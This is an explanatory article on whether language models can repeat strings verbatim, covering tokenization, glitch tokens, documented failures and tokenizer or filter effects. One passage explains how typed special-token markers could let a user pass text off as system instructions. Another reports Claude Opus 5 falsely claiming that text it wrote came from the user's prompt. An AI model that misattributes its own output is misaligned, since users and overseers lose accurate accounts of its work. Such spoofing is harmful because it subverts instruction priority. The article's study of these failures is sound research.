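# Can a language model repeat any string exactly, and why do some strings defeat it?

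## How a language model reads a string and repeats it

A repetition test asks a language model to return a given string unchanged, and any difference between input and output counts as a failure. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, ran this test on ten open-weight models, once for every entry in each model's vocabulary (the fixed list of text units that a model can read or write). The models failed to copy between 6.8% and 9.6% of their entries. Qwen3.8-27B did best, with 231,436 correct copies and 16,884 failures. These rates probably overstate how often an ordinary user would see failures, because many entries are odd fragments that rarely appear alone in normal text. But models can also fail on strings made entirely of ordinary pieces. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, gave Qwen3.5 a string of 300 copies of one character and in one trial got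 an empty reply.

Models fail to repeat strings for several reasons. Some strings contain a vocabulary entry that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. Others consist of familiar pieces but are so repetitive that the copying mechanism can no longer distinguish one position from another. Sometimes the model could copy the string, but a rule or filter prevents it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what happens to a string between the prompt and the reply.

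### Tokens and the vocabulary

Language models process text as tokens. A token is a unit of text with its own ID number, and it may be a word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or part of a character. A program called the tokenizer converts text into token IDs and back. The models that Tang and colleagues tested have vocabularies ranging from 32,000 tokens (Mistral-7B) to 262,144 (the Gemma 4 models).

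Fragments are a compromise between single characters and whole words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), a mathematical description of the network design behind nearly all current language models, gives the usual reasons for using them. Single characters make sequences very long. Whole words need a huge vocabulary, which still has no entries for newly coined words.

Most developers choose the fragments with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair of units in a sample of text. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted BPE from a data-compression method and includes a short program that runs it on a toy sample of four words: *low* (5 occurrences), *lower* (2), *newest* (6) and *widest* (3). The program starts from single characters, with a marker, written here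 as a dot, at the end of each word. It then counts the adjacent pairs. Three pairs tie for most frequent, *e* + *s*, *s* + *t* and *t* + ·, each occurring six times in *newest* and three times in *widest*. The program merges the one it counted first, *e* + *s*, into a new unit, *es*, and then counts again.

The table gives the first five merges. The last column applies them to *lowest*, which is not one of the four sample words.

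| Merge | Pair | Count | New unit | *lowest* after this merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | | l, o, w, e, s, t, · |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | l, o, w, es, t, · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | l, o, w, est, · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· | l, o, w, est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | lo, w, est· |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low | low, est· |

Five more merges add *ne*, *new*, *newest·*, *low·* and *wi*, and then the program stops. The vocabulary now has 21 entries, made up of 11 starting symbols and 10 merged units. To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. *Newest* becomes one token, *lowest* becomes two, and *wider* becomes five (*wi*, *d*, *e*, *r* and the end marker). These splits depend only on frequency in the sample, not on the fact that *est* is an English suffix.

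Most current tokenizers start from bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text, so they can encode any string. The procedure is otherwise the same, and as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Broken Tokens?*, it always gives the same tokens for the same text. The split that the tokenizer produces is called the string's canonical tokenization. Many vocabularies have separate entries for a word with a space in front of it and the same word without one.

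*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) points out that developers typically train the tokenizer separately from the model and on a smaller dataset. The vocabulary can therefore include under-trained tokens, which rarely appear in the model's training data.

Each entry gets a number, or ID. If the 11 starting symbols take the IDs 1 to 11 and the merged units follow from 12, then *lowest* is the pair 16, 14. The model receives those two numbers and no letters. The number 14 doesn't indicate an *e*, an *s* or a *t*, so the model has to learn any link between the token and its spelling in training. Tang and colleagues also asked their models to spell out every entry, and their counts imply that Qwen3.8-27B correctly repeated 6,822 entries that it could not spell. This is unsurprising, because a model can copy a whole token without breaking it into letters.

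### One repetition from start to finish

Suppose the prompt is "Repeat the string: lowest" and the toy vocabulary also covers the words of the instruction. For realistic sizes, we can use gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 36 layers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

**Text to IDs.** The tokenizer converts the prompt into a row of numbers called IDs, in which *lowest* becomes 16, 14. The chat software adds special tokens, which are reserved for marking structure, such as the start of a user's turn or the end of a text. Their IDs belong to the same vocabulary as those of ordinary tokens.

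**IDs to input vectors.** The model has a table with one learned list of numbers for each token, called the token's input vector (or input embedding). It uses the token's ID to look up this vector, which has 2,880 numbers in gpt-oss-120b. After the lookup, the network works with the vector and no longer uses the ID. The network also needs information about each token's position. Phuong and Hutter point out that without it, the network would treat a text as an unordered bag of words, so it could not distinguish the sequence 16, 14 from 14, 16.

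**Layers.** The vectors pass through the layers one after another, and each layer updates the vector at every position. Most of the computation in a layer treats each position on its own. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. From the vector at the current position it computes a query *q*, and from the vector at each visible position *t* it computes a key *k*(*t*) and a value *v*(*t*). The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets:

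weight(*t*) = exp(*q* · *k*(*t*) / √*d*) / Σ exp(*q* · *k*(*s*) / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in the query vector, the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results, and the sum runs over all visible positions *s*. Attention then returns the average of the values, using these weights. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

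To repeat a string, a model has to use attention to bring information that identifies the next token from the source string to the position where it is about to write. Much of this seems to be done by induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current context and copy what followed it. Distance can also matter, because some layers may have a limited attention span. OpenAI's model alternates between layers with full attention and layers whose attention spans only 128 tokens, so when the source is further back than that, only half of the layers can reach it directly.

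**Output vectors and logits.** After the last layer, the vector at the final position, *h*, has to become a choice among 201,088 tokens. For this the model has a second learned list of numbers for each token, its output vector *u*(*v*), also called its output embedding. The raw score, or logit, of token *v* is the dot product of the two:

*z*(*v*) = *u*(*v*) · *h*

The more closely *h* lines up with a token's output vector, the higher the logit.

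Some models use one matrix for both the input vectors and the output vectors, which is called tied embeddings. Land and Bartolo list GPT-2 and the first Gemma models among the examples. The gpt-oss models appear to use two separate matrices. One matrix of 201,088 by 2,880 holds about 579 million numbers, and OpenAI reports twice that, 1.16 billion, for the input and output vectors together. With separate matrices, a token can have a good input vector and a poor output vector, or the reverse, and the model needs both to be good to repeat the token.

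**Softmax.** The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary:

*p*(*v*) = exp(*z*(*v*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*w*))

Suppose *low* has a logit of 12, *lo* has 9, *l* has 4, and every other token's logit is low enough to ignore. The probabilities are then about 95%, 5% and 0.03%. They depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 100 to every logit would not change them.

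**Choosing a token.** Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the token with the highest probability, here *low*. Tang and colleagues decode this way so that the same input gives the same output every time. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, but then even a model that has learned to copy well can pick a wrong token. If each token has a 99.9% chance of being right, a copy of 1,000 tokens comes out intact only about 37% of the time. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, though the right token must still have the highest probability at every step.

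**Repeating and stopping.** The new token joins the end of the context, and the computation runs again for the next position. This time *est·* should have the highest logit. After that, the model has to write the end-of-text token, which makes it stop. Guo and colleagues include stopping in their definition of a copy, so a model that copies every token and then keeps writing has failed. To copy a source of *L* tokens, the model must make *L* + 1 correct choices in a row, one for each token and one for the end-of-text token.

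**IDs back to text.** The tokenizer looks up 16 and 14, joins their text, and the user reads *lowest*.

The model reconstructs the string token by token, using the same learned numbers that it uses to write anything else. It never runs anything like the "copy" command that lets an ordinary program duplicate a string in one instruction, without error.

### What counts as verbatim

"Verbatim" here means an exact match of bytes, which is stricter than a check by eye. A model fails if it drops a leading space or adds a full stop. It also fails if it swaps straight and curly quotation marks, because a straight one takes up one byte in the usual encoding (UTF-8) and a curly one takes up three. The letter *é* can be encoded as a single character or as a plain *e* followed by a combining accent. The two look identical on screen, but swapping them also breaks the match.

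The copy's tokens, however, need not match the prompt's. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes the tokenizer as two functions. One maps a string to its canonical tokens, and the other maps any token sequence back to a string. Many token sequences map to the same string. With the 21 toy entries, *lowest* can be written in twelve ways, since *low* has three splits and *est·* has four. With a real vocabulary, even a short greeting such as "Hello, world" can be written in hundreds of ways. If the model in the example had picked its second choice, *lo*, and continued with *w* and *est·*, its IDs would have differed from those in the prompt, but the copy would still have been perfect.

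### Why testers use so simple a task

A repetition test has only one correct answer, and the prompt contains it, so the model needs no facts and hardly any reasoning. If it fails, the likely cause is an error in handling the string or a rule against repeating it. A wrong answer about the capital of a country is harder to explain, because the model may have lacked the knowledge, misread the question or been asked an ambiguous one. The prompt in a repetition test must still mark where the string begins and ends, or the model may copy too much or too little simply because the boundaries are unclear. Guo and colleagues put a dollar sign before the string and a full stop after it.

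Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, also argue that copying is worth testing. They concede that it hardly requires the intelligence of a large language model, but they argue that any intelligent agent should be able to do it, and that software agents depend on it when they move a parameter from a configuration file into a function call. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on a substantial share of the test strings, although every string fitted easily into the models' context windows. These failures show that a model that is good at hard problems can still copy a string incorrectly. Wen and colleagues chose strings with many repeated parts, however, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often models miscopy everyday text.

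The test alone cannot identify which stage failed. A poor input vector, a copying circuit that fetched the wrong token and a low logit for the right one can all lead to the same wrong word. A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes a model behave abnormally, whatever the cause. Land and Bartolo, however, apply the term to tokens that are nearly or entirely absent from training, which makes one particular cause part of the definition. To find such tokens, they first pick out suspects from the model's learned vectors, then use repetition prompts to check whether the model has trouble producing them.

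## What models return when repetition fails

### The 2023 discovery

The best-known repetition failures were found by accident. In January 2023 two researchers sorted the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 into groups with similar input vectors, then looked up the token nearest the centre of each group. The same few strings kept appearing regardless of the group's topic, among them "cloneembedreportprint", " TheNitromeFan" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token). A web search explained none of them, so they asked ChatGPT. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, report that it repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception", consistently over many attempts. The strings look like leftovers from Reddit threads, game logs and online shops, which the models had probably seen little of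 in training.

ChatGPT gave users no control over how it chose tokens, and OpenAI kept changing it, so Rumbelow and Watkins switched to a GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta. They asked it to repeat the strings in twelve slightly different wordings. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to 0. At that setting a model should always pick the most likely token and so give the same reply to the same prompt, but with these tokens the replies often varied. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", the model first replied "You're a jerk", and in later attempts it often said it didn't understand. For " guiActiveUn", it replied "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often.

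They guess that rounding errors cause this. Computers calculate logits with limited precision, and the last digits can differ slightly from run to run. If the best token has a logit of 12 and the runner-up has 9, an error of 0.001 doesn't change their order. But if an unfamiliar token leaves the model with two candidates at 12.0003 and 12.0001, the same error can determine the first word, which then affects the rest of the reply. One API user noticed that the probability of a likely token could shift by about 1% between identical calls, even on ordinary prompts, so the small errors seem real, but the near-ties are still conjecture.

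Rumbelow and Watkins also ran all 50,257 tokens through davinci-instruct-beta. They ignored capitals and quotation marks when comparing output with input, a looser standard than a byte-for-byte match. This left a few thousand possible failures, which they gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. They dropped every token ChatGPT copied, leaving 374, of which they judged 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones are often word fragments that rarely stand alone. ChatGPT turned "bsite" into "website" and "ignty" into "sovereignty", although it could write the fragments in other contexts. Because the list includes only tokens that both models failed to repeat, each model alone probably fails on more than 374.

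The follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), tested 85 of the anomalous tokens on three older models whose vectors anyone can inspect: two sizes of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, which has the same vocabulary. None had been trained to follow instructions, so a plain request to repeat something almost never worked. Instead, the prompt showed three completed examples of copying, using "Turntable", " expectation" and "215", and left a fourth for the model to complete. For comparison, the post also tested the models on 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

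| Model | Anomalous tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings are the most useful control. Most of them almost certainly never appeared in GPT-J's training data, yet it copied every one, so a string doesn't need to be familiar or meaningful to be repeated correctly. The familiarity of its tokens is what matters, and a random string of letters and digits splits into short, common ones. GPT2-small's results are harder to interpret because it also failed on 18 ordinary words, so some of its 67 failures on anomalous tokens may just reflect a general weakness at repeating strings.

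GPT-J is much bigger than GPT2-xl but did far worse, so size does not explain the pattern. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that the anomalous tokens lie near the average of all input vectors in GPT2-small and GPT-J, but unusually far from it in GPT2-xl, and they suggest that closeness to the average makes a token harder to repeat. Three models are too few to establish this. The comparison also lacks a control set of ordinary single tokens that seldom appear by themselves, such as "ignty", so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to the anomalous tokens.

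### Li and colleagues' five symptoms

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, made the first systematic attempt to classify the replies. They tested seven models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, on three vocabularies totalling 182,517 tokens. Each model had to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens and state its length, at temperature 0 and with five runs per experiment. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. This gave 7,895 glitch tokens, but the rule is very broad, because a token counts even if the model repeats it perfectly and only miscounts its letters.

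Three of the researchers independently sorted the faulty replies, then agreed on five categories. The table gives the range of each category's share across the seven models for the repetition task only.

| Category | What the model does | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | Returns the string with small errors | "romatic" → "romantic" (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 1.9–27.3% |
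| Incapability | States that it can't do the task | An offensive word → an apology (GPT-4) | 0–1.0% |
| Hallucinatory completion | Returns something unrelated or wrongly related | " davidjl" → "justice" (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 0.8–15.5% |
| Question repetition | Restates the request or asks for clarification | "BundleOrNil" → "Of course! Here is the repeated string:" (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 16.2–27.8% |
| Random characters | Answers a token that has no letters with arbitrary symbols | "]!=" → "]=!=" (GPT-4) | 29.7–80.2% |

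Random characters are the most common symptom in every model, partly because of how the category is defined. The other four categories depend only on the reply, while this one also requires that the input contain no letters. GPT-4's reply "]=!=" differs from the original token by one added character, an error that would count as a spelling mistake if the token were made of letters. Tokens without letters make up 48% of GPT-4's glitch tokens, so the 72% share of random characters in its repetition failures reflects which tokens it fails on as much as how it fails.

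Spelling mistakes and hallucinatory completions are also hard to tell apart. Llama2-13b-chat returned the German word "wurden" ("were") as "werden" ("become"). Li and colleagues count this as a misspelling because only one letter changed, though "werden" is itself a real word. When GPT-4 changed "NoArgsConstructor" to "NoSuchElementException", they counted it as hallucinatory, though both are names from Java programming and start with "No".

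The categories also overlap in two GPT-4 replies from the spelling task. In one, the model stated that the string was empty, and in the other that the question contained no string. Li and colleagues classify the first as incapability and the second as question repetition. In their example of incapability in the repetition task, GPT-4 apologised and declined to repeat an offensive word. This looks like the result of a safety rule, but their own definition of a glitch token excludes replies in which the model raises a safety objection.

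### Kinds of failure in documented cases

The five categories do not cover insults, replies that stop too soon or replies that never stop. The cases below include these, and one reply can be of more than one kind.

The longest-documented failure is returning a different word, which varies by model. In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, a Twitter thread from February 2023, one user reports that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 very reliably gave "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", while text-davinci-002 gave "disperse". The user had used such replies to work out which models descended from which. Davinci-instruct-beta's replies were less specific to the token. Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer", appeared in about 15% of the many thousands of replies they collected, whichever anomalous token they had asked for.

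GPT-4 still had the problem. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, relays a case in which GPT-4 read the string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". These errors are between substitutions and misspellings, because they keep some of the right letters. Willison gives the token's ID as 23282, but that number comes from GPT-2's vocabulary, which GPT-4 doesn't use. Li and colleagues provide better evidence that GPT-4 reads " davidjl" as one token. They tested vocabulary entries one by one and list it for GPT-3.5-turbo, which shares GPT-4's tokenizer.

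The problem also occurs in models from companies other than OpenAI. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) summarises an exploration of two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The system prompt, which sets the rules for a conversation, told them to repeat the requested string and nothing else. They treated " Nameeee" sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression. The account is second-hand and gives no failure rates, so it shows little beyond the fact that the error occurred.

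In September 2025, GPT-5 was asked to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", and replied "ആളുകൾ", which is Malayalam for "people". The language and script are wrong, but the meaning is close. If this was more than luck, the model had learned roughly what the string means without learning how to write it, which is the reverse of what happens when a model copies a nonsense string. But this is only one published reply, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern.

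Some replies start correctly and then go wrong. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat long anomalous tokens that contain shorter ones, it sometimes returned only the part before the next anomalous piece. Davinci-instruct-beta answered "cloneembedreportprint" with "clone this" and "clone my clone", and Li and colleagues got "clonenetesla" from text-davinci-003. So these models had some information about the token's spelling, at least its beginning.

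Evasive replies imply that there is nothing to repeat or that the model isn't allowed to repeat it. Davinci-instruct-beta returned "I can't hear you" and "You are not authorized to access this information". Nothing suggests that OpenAI had restricted strings such as " externalToEVA", but a reader who sees only the second reply can't distinguish it from a real refusal.

A model that can't repeat a string may still be able to write it. In reply to "龍喚士", which Google Translate renders as "dragon caller", davinci-instruct-beta could produce " Dragonbound". When Rumbelow and Watkins asked it to repeat " Dragonbound", it answered "Deity" to all twelve wordings of the request. The model may have written " Dragonbound" from smaller, familiar tokens, which would look identical on screen.

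The insults attracted the most attention. Davinci-instruct-beta answered "?????-?????-" with an obscene insult, and Li and colleagues report the same insult from text-davinci-003 at temperature 0, apparently for the same string. Because two research teams saw it in two models, this result is better supported than most of the cases here. But both models belong to the GPT-3 family, and the evasions that Rumbelow and Watkins got from GPT-2 and GPT-J were mostly bland apologies. The insults therefore seem to reflect how these particular GPT-3 models responded when the input gave them little information.

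When asked to repeat an anomalous token, ChatGPT usually stopped early, writing an opening quotation mark and then nothing. We would expect this if the end-of-text token had a higher logit than any piece of the string. However, the ChatGPT interface displayed only the finished text, so a filter or a fault in the streaming software would have looked the same to the user.

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by looping. Asked to repeat " attRot", davinci-instruct-beta began spelling out letters and then looped, producing "y e l l o w b y e l l o w b". GPT2-xl sometimes repeated "I am the one who is the one who is", but small models often loop under greedy decoding whatever the prompt, so its loops are weaker evidence about the tokens.

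### How much one reply can show

Most of these cases reached the public as screenshots or short quotations, often of a single reply. One failure in one run proves that the failure is possible but is almost no evidence of how often it happens. By the standard exact method, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The public cases are also a biased sample, because people post the failures and not the correct copies that came before them.

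A single reply also doesn't show that the string caused the failure. To show that, a tester has to change the string and keep the rest of the prompt the same, as Rumbelow and Watkins did with their words and nonsense strings. The result may also go out of date quickly. When asked to repeat " Smartstocks", ChatGPT first replied "Followers", then "406" a couple of weeks later, and after that it stalled. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched the problem in ChatGPT, although davinci-instruct-beta still had it.

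### Loops and stray text in 2026 models

Most reports from 2026 describe models that got stuck or wrote stray text during tasks that didn't involve repeating a string. These cases aren't failed repetition tests, but they show that some of the same symptoms occur in other work.

The best-supported report of a loop involves Claude Opus 4.6. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes about a thousand tokens of "are" in the model's reasoning. A reply on Cursor's forum calls this a known issue and mentions earlier cases with DeepSeek and Codex models. The other reports rest only on users' accounts. *Gemini 2.5 Pro enters infinite "\b" repetition loop (65k+ tokens billed)* (2026) describes a stream of backspace characters that ran to the output limit. *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop (Spamming "!") when thinking* describes the model repeating an exclamation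 mark until it filled a 256,000-token context window. The user was trying the model within an hour of its release on Nvidia's service, so the hosting may be at fault rather than the model.

Some 2026 models repeated themselves without getting stuck in a loop. In *Regression: Double responses in apps*, a developer reports that GPT-5.5 wrote its answer and then a nearly identical second copy. The developer compared the token bills and concluded that the model had generated both copies, which rules out a display error.

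One loop ended by itself. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes a run in which Opus 5 drafted a suitable reply within about 1,500 characters, then wrote "Done." 27 times and "Final." 23 times, among other one-word lines. After more than 5,000 characters, it wrote that it was stuck in a loop, then gave the reply it had drafted.

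OpenAI's models also produced odd strings that nobody had requested. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026), in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* ("Why does ChatGPT keep stuffing porn and gambling ads into titles?"), traces the first reports to late January, when fragments of Chinese gambling advertisements appeared in the output of the coding tool Codex during long sessions with GPT-5.3. In February, GPT-5.2 returned a string of Chinese and Thai gambling slogans instead of a tool call, although the developer had used a clean system prompt and no web search. OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the problem on 25 July and expected a future model to fix it, but by mid-August the fragments were appearing in ordinary ChatGPT users' conversation titles.

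Many users reported this problem and OpenAI confirmed it, but the cause is less certain. 爱范儿 suspects vocabulary entries made up of gambling and pornography spam, and OpenAI's recent vocabularies contain many of these. However, the outlet calls its conclusions preliminary, and a model can also write an advertisement from ordinary tokens.

### The Claude Opus 5 case

In late July 2026 users found that Claude Opus 5 gave very strange replies to the words "see the below" with a dash on the next line. The replies read like messages from a user, including informal requests, transcripts of text messages and worries about eating disorders. They point to a fault other than a glitch token, although the title of the forum post that spread the example, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, suggests one. When people asked Opus 5 why it had written this text, it consistently claimed that the text came from their prompt.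 The prompt "see the math proof below" produced a proof, and "see the story below" produced a story.

A model that does this has read the words correctly. According to the post, this happens because Opus 5 treats the user's message as unfinished and continues it, as a model does before it has learned to answer as an assistant.

The blogger at Austin's Nerdy Things tested a related trigger in 1,369 API calls. A message of three hyphens, which marks a dividing line in the formatting language Markdown, produced replies averaging 1,326 tokens, and many of these replies were invented stories or documents. Replies to two hyphens averaged 96 tokens, and Opus 5 correctly replied that the message looked empty. An HTML tag for the same dividing line had no effect.

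The most informative trial used the header of a text file, cut off after the word "post". Opus 5 continued from the exact characters in the prompt, beginning its replies with "_id" and "_title" to form "post_id" and "post_title". When the blogger cut off an ordinary sentence in the middle of a word, the model detected the break in all twelve runs.

With no system prompt, Opus 5 responded to three hyphens with a document in 7 to 10 of 12 runs, depending on the settings, but it did so in none of 24 runs when a line told it that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface. The hyphens were the same in both conditions, so a badly learned token is an unlikely cause. Opus 5 more probably had trouble telling where the user's turn ended.

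This is one blogger's study, and Claude itself ran the trials and drafted the analysis. The blogger did publish the scripts and raw replies, and a GPT model checked the statistics. Replies to ten identical calls ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens.

Results varied just as much when users tried to reproduce "see the below". In the comments on *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, one user got the effect about 70% of the time, while another got nothing in more than 30 tries on Claude's website and then succeeded through the API. Chance can't explain that gap, because at a true rate of 70% the odds of 30 misses in a row are far below one in a trillion. Some users suspected that Anthropic had patched the website, and one thought that it treated accounts differently. Neither source reports asking Opus 5 to repeat "see the below" and the dash, which would be the most direct check.

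## Strings altered or blocked by rules around the model

Ordinary software around a language model converts text to tokens, checks requests and sometimes inspects replies. Any of these steps can prevent an exact copy, even if the model has learned every token in the string well.

### Conversions that lose information

Some tokenizers simplify text to keep the vocabulary small. The "uncased" version of BERT, a 2018 model from Google, converts every letter to lowercase. Other common rules replace unusual Unicode characters with plainer ones, shorten runs of spaces, or map every character outside the vocabulary to a single "unknown" token.

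The table shows the result of applying all four rules in turn to one string. The symbol ␣ marks a space. NFKC is a standard Unicode procedure that, among other things, turns superscript digits into ordinary ones.

| Rule | String after this rule |
|---|---|
| start | Polish␣␣5²☂ |
| Lowercase everything | polish␣␣5²☂ |
| Normalise Unicode (NFKC) | polish␣␣52☂ |
| Collapse runs of spaces | polish␣52☂ |
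| Replace unknown characters | polish␣52 + unknown token |

The tokenizer can't reverse any of these steps. The nationality "Polish" has become the verb "polish", "5²" has become "52", and a snowman would have produced the same IDs as the umbrella.

A better model would not help. Suppose that strings *A* and *B* give the same IDs. The model then receives the same input for both, so it has the same probabilities for its reply:

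*p*(returns *A*) + *p*(returns *B*) ≤ 1

If two or more strings share the same token IDs, a model using greedy decoding must fail to repeat at least one of them. If 100 strings share the same IDs, the average success rate across them can't exceed 1%.

Byte-level BPE avoids most of this loss because a tokenizer that starts from bytes can represent any character. In UTF-8 the umbrella is three bytes, written in hexadecimal as E2 98 82. Capital and small letters have different bytes, and two spaces are two bytes. Other tokenizers work mainly with whole characters but use single bytes for characters missing from their vocabulary. Land and Bartolo found that the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families have a token for every byte.

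Even with a lossless tokenizer, a model may fail to repeat a string if its developers cleaned the training text differently from the text users send. GPT-2's tokenizer preserves tabs, for example, but the model apparently never learned to handle them. The tab, the carriage return and every other ASCII control character except the newline appear to be untrained in GPT-2, and Land and Bartolo suspect a mismatch of this kind.

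A tokenizer can alter a string if it lacks one of the string's bytes. Valid UTF-8 uses only 243 of the 256 possible byte values, so a tokenizer can safely omit the other 13. The tokenizer for StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code, also lacks F1, one of the 243. Land and Bartolo report that it replaces this byte with the end-of-text token. This is probably worse than using an ordinary unknown token, because the end-of-text token normally separates unrelated documents, and the model may treat the rest of the string as the start of a new one.

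Few users will ever see this, because in UTF-8 the byte F1 can only begin characters numbered U+40000 to U+7FFFF, and Unicode has not assigned any characters in that range. The Spanish letter *ñ* has the Unicode number F1, but UTF-8 stores it as C3 B1, so StarCoder2 can read it.

### Tokens that ordinary text cannot produce

Many vocabularies also contain tokens that a user can't type into a prompt, such as partial UTF-8 tokens. These hold only some of a character's bytes, for example E2 98 without the 82 that completes the umbrella character (☂). BPE creates them when it builds a character over several merges and keeps the intermediate steps. They can't be displayed alone, so most software shows a replacement symbol (�). A model can still use them to write the umbrella, but it has to output every piece correctly.

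An unreachable token has displayable text, but the tokenizer never produces that token. Land and Bartolo test for this by decoding an ID to text, encoding that text again and checking whether the same ID comes back. If someone added *lowest·* to the toy vocabulary as number 22 without adding a merge that builds it, the tokenizer would still convert *lowest* to 16, 14, so number 22 would fail the check.

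Tokens typically become unreachable because of configuration errors or conflicts between learned entries and entries that developers added by hand. Cohere's Command R and R+ have more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, all of which look untrained. This needn't stop the models from repeating an emoji, because it reaches them as a different sequence of tokens. But testers who feed token IDs directly to a model may find a failure that no typed prompt could cause.

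An unreachable token may still have been trained. In the OLMo models, Land and Bartolo found over 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, many of which the model seemed to have seen in training. They traced this partly to a change in the tokenizer software, so whether a token is reachable can depend on the software version as well as the vocabulary.

### Special tokens typed as plain text

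Special tokens have written names, which a user can type, for example when asking about a chat program's code. The software must then process the typed name either as ordinary characters or as the special token.

Whether the tokenizer treats typed markers as special tokens also affects security. The gpt-oss models use special tokens to mark where messages begin and end, and OpenAI trained the models to give system messages priority over user messages. If the tokenizer accepted typed markers as real ones, a user could make part of a message look as if it came from the system.

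Developers have four main options:

| Treatment | What the model receives | Likely result of a repetition test |
|---|---|---|
| Encode as a control token | One reserved ID | Hard to predict, and possibly an empty reply |
| Split into ordinary text | Several ordinary tokens | Usually a correct copy |
| Strip | Nothing where the marker was | A copy with a gap, or a reply that there is no string |
| Reject the request | Nothing | An error message |

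Encoding the marker as a control token often makes a correct copy impossible, because the model may never have had to write that token. Land and Bartolo give an extreme example from AI21's Jamba v0.1 model. Its start-of-text token had clearly appeared in training, yet the highest probability the model assigned to writing it was about one in 100 million. This makes sense if the token appeared only at the beginning of the input, where it was never the right next token.

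If the model copies the end-of-text token correctly, generation stops and the user sees nothing, so the text fails the test even though every token was right.

Splitting gives the best chance of a correct copy, because the model receives brackets and letters that it can reproduce like any others. Splitting can also happen by mistake. The Gemma and Yi models had special tokens for HTML tags, but their tokenizers split the tags before they could be matched to those tokens. Google's Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem.

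The opposite mistake seems to have affected training data. Land and Bartolo expected tokens such as the mask marker, which stands for a hidden word, to be completely untrained, but in many models they weren't. A likely explanation is that code repositories and guides contained these tokens' names as ordinary text, which the tokenizers encoded as the real special tokens.

If the software strips the marker, the model may correctly reply that there is nothing to repeat. GPT-4 gave two replies like this in Li and colleagues' spelling task, but there is no evidence that stripping caused them. If the software rejects the request, the model never runs, so the rejection isn't evidence of whether the model can repeat the string.

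Special tokens can also appear in output when nobody typed them. Mistral's "large" model occasionally answered Land and Bartolo's repetition prompts with a tool-call marker or a numbered control token. Mistral had not consistently published tokenizer details for its hosted models, but both tokens later appeared in the tokenizer of one of its open models.

### Checks on requests and replies

Some systems block a reply that the model could have written, sometimes after it has begun. Around the start of December 2024, ChatGPT users found that it would not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped partway through its answer, deleted the text already on screen and showed "I'm unable to produce a response", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood,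 Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Some users suspected that "David Mayer" was a glitch token. *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* gives two reasons to doubt this. The classic glitch tokens had not produced this error message, and most tokenizers would split the name at the space, so it would not be a single token.

An Ars Technica article instead attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user sees it. Zittrain's experience supports this. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), which he co-founded, quotes him as saying that ChatGPT also broke down when his name was the answer to a question. If the name wasn't in the question, the filter must have been reacting to the reply. Willison adds that OpenAI's API was unaffected, which suggests that the cause was in the ChatGPT apps and not in the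 model.

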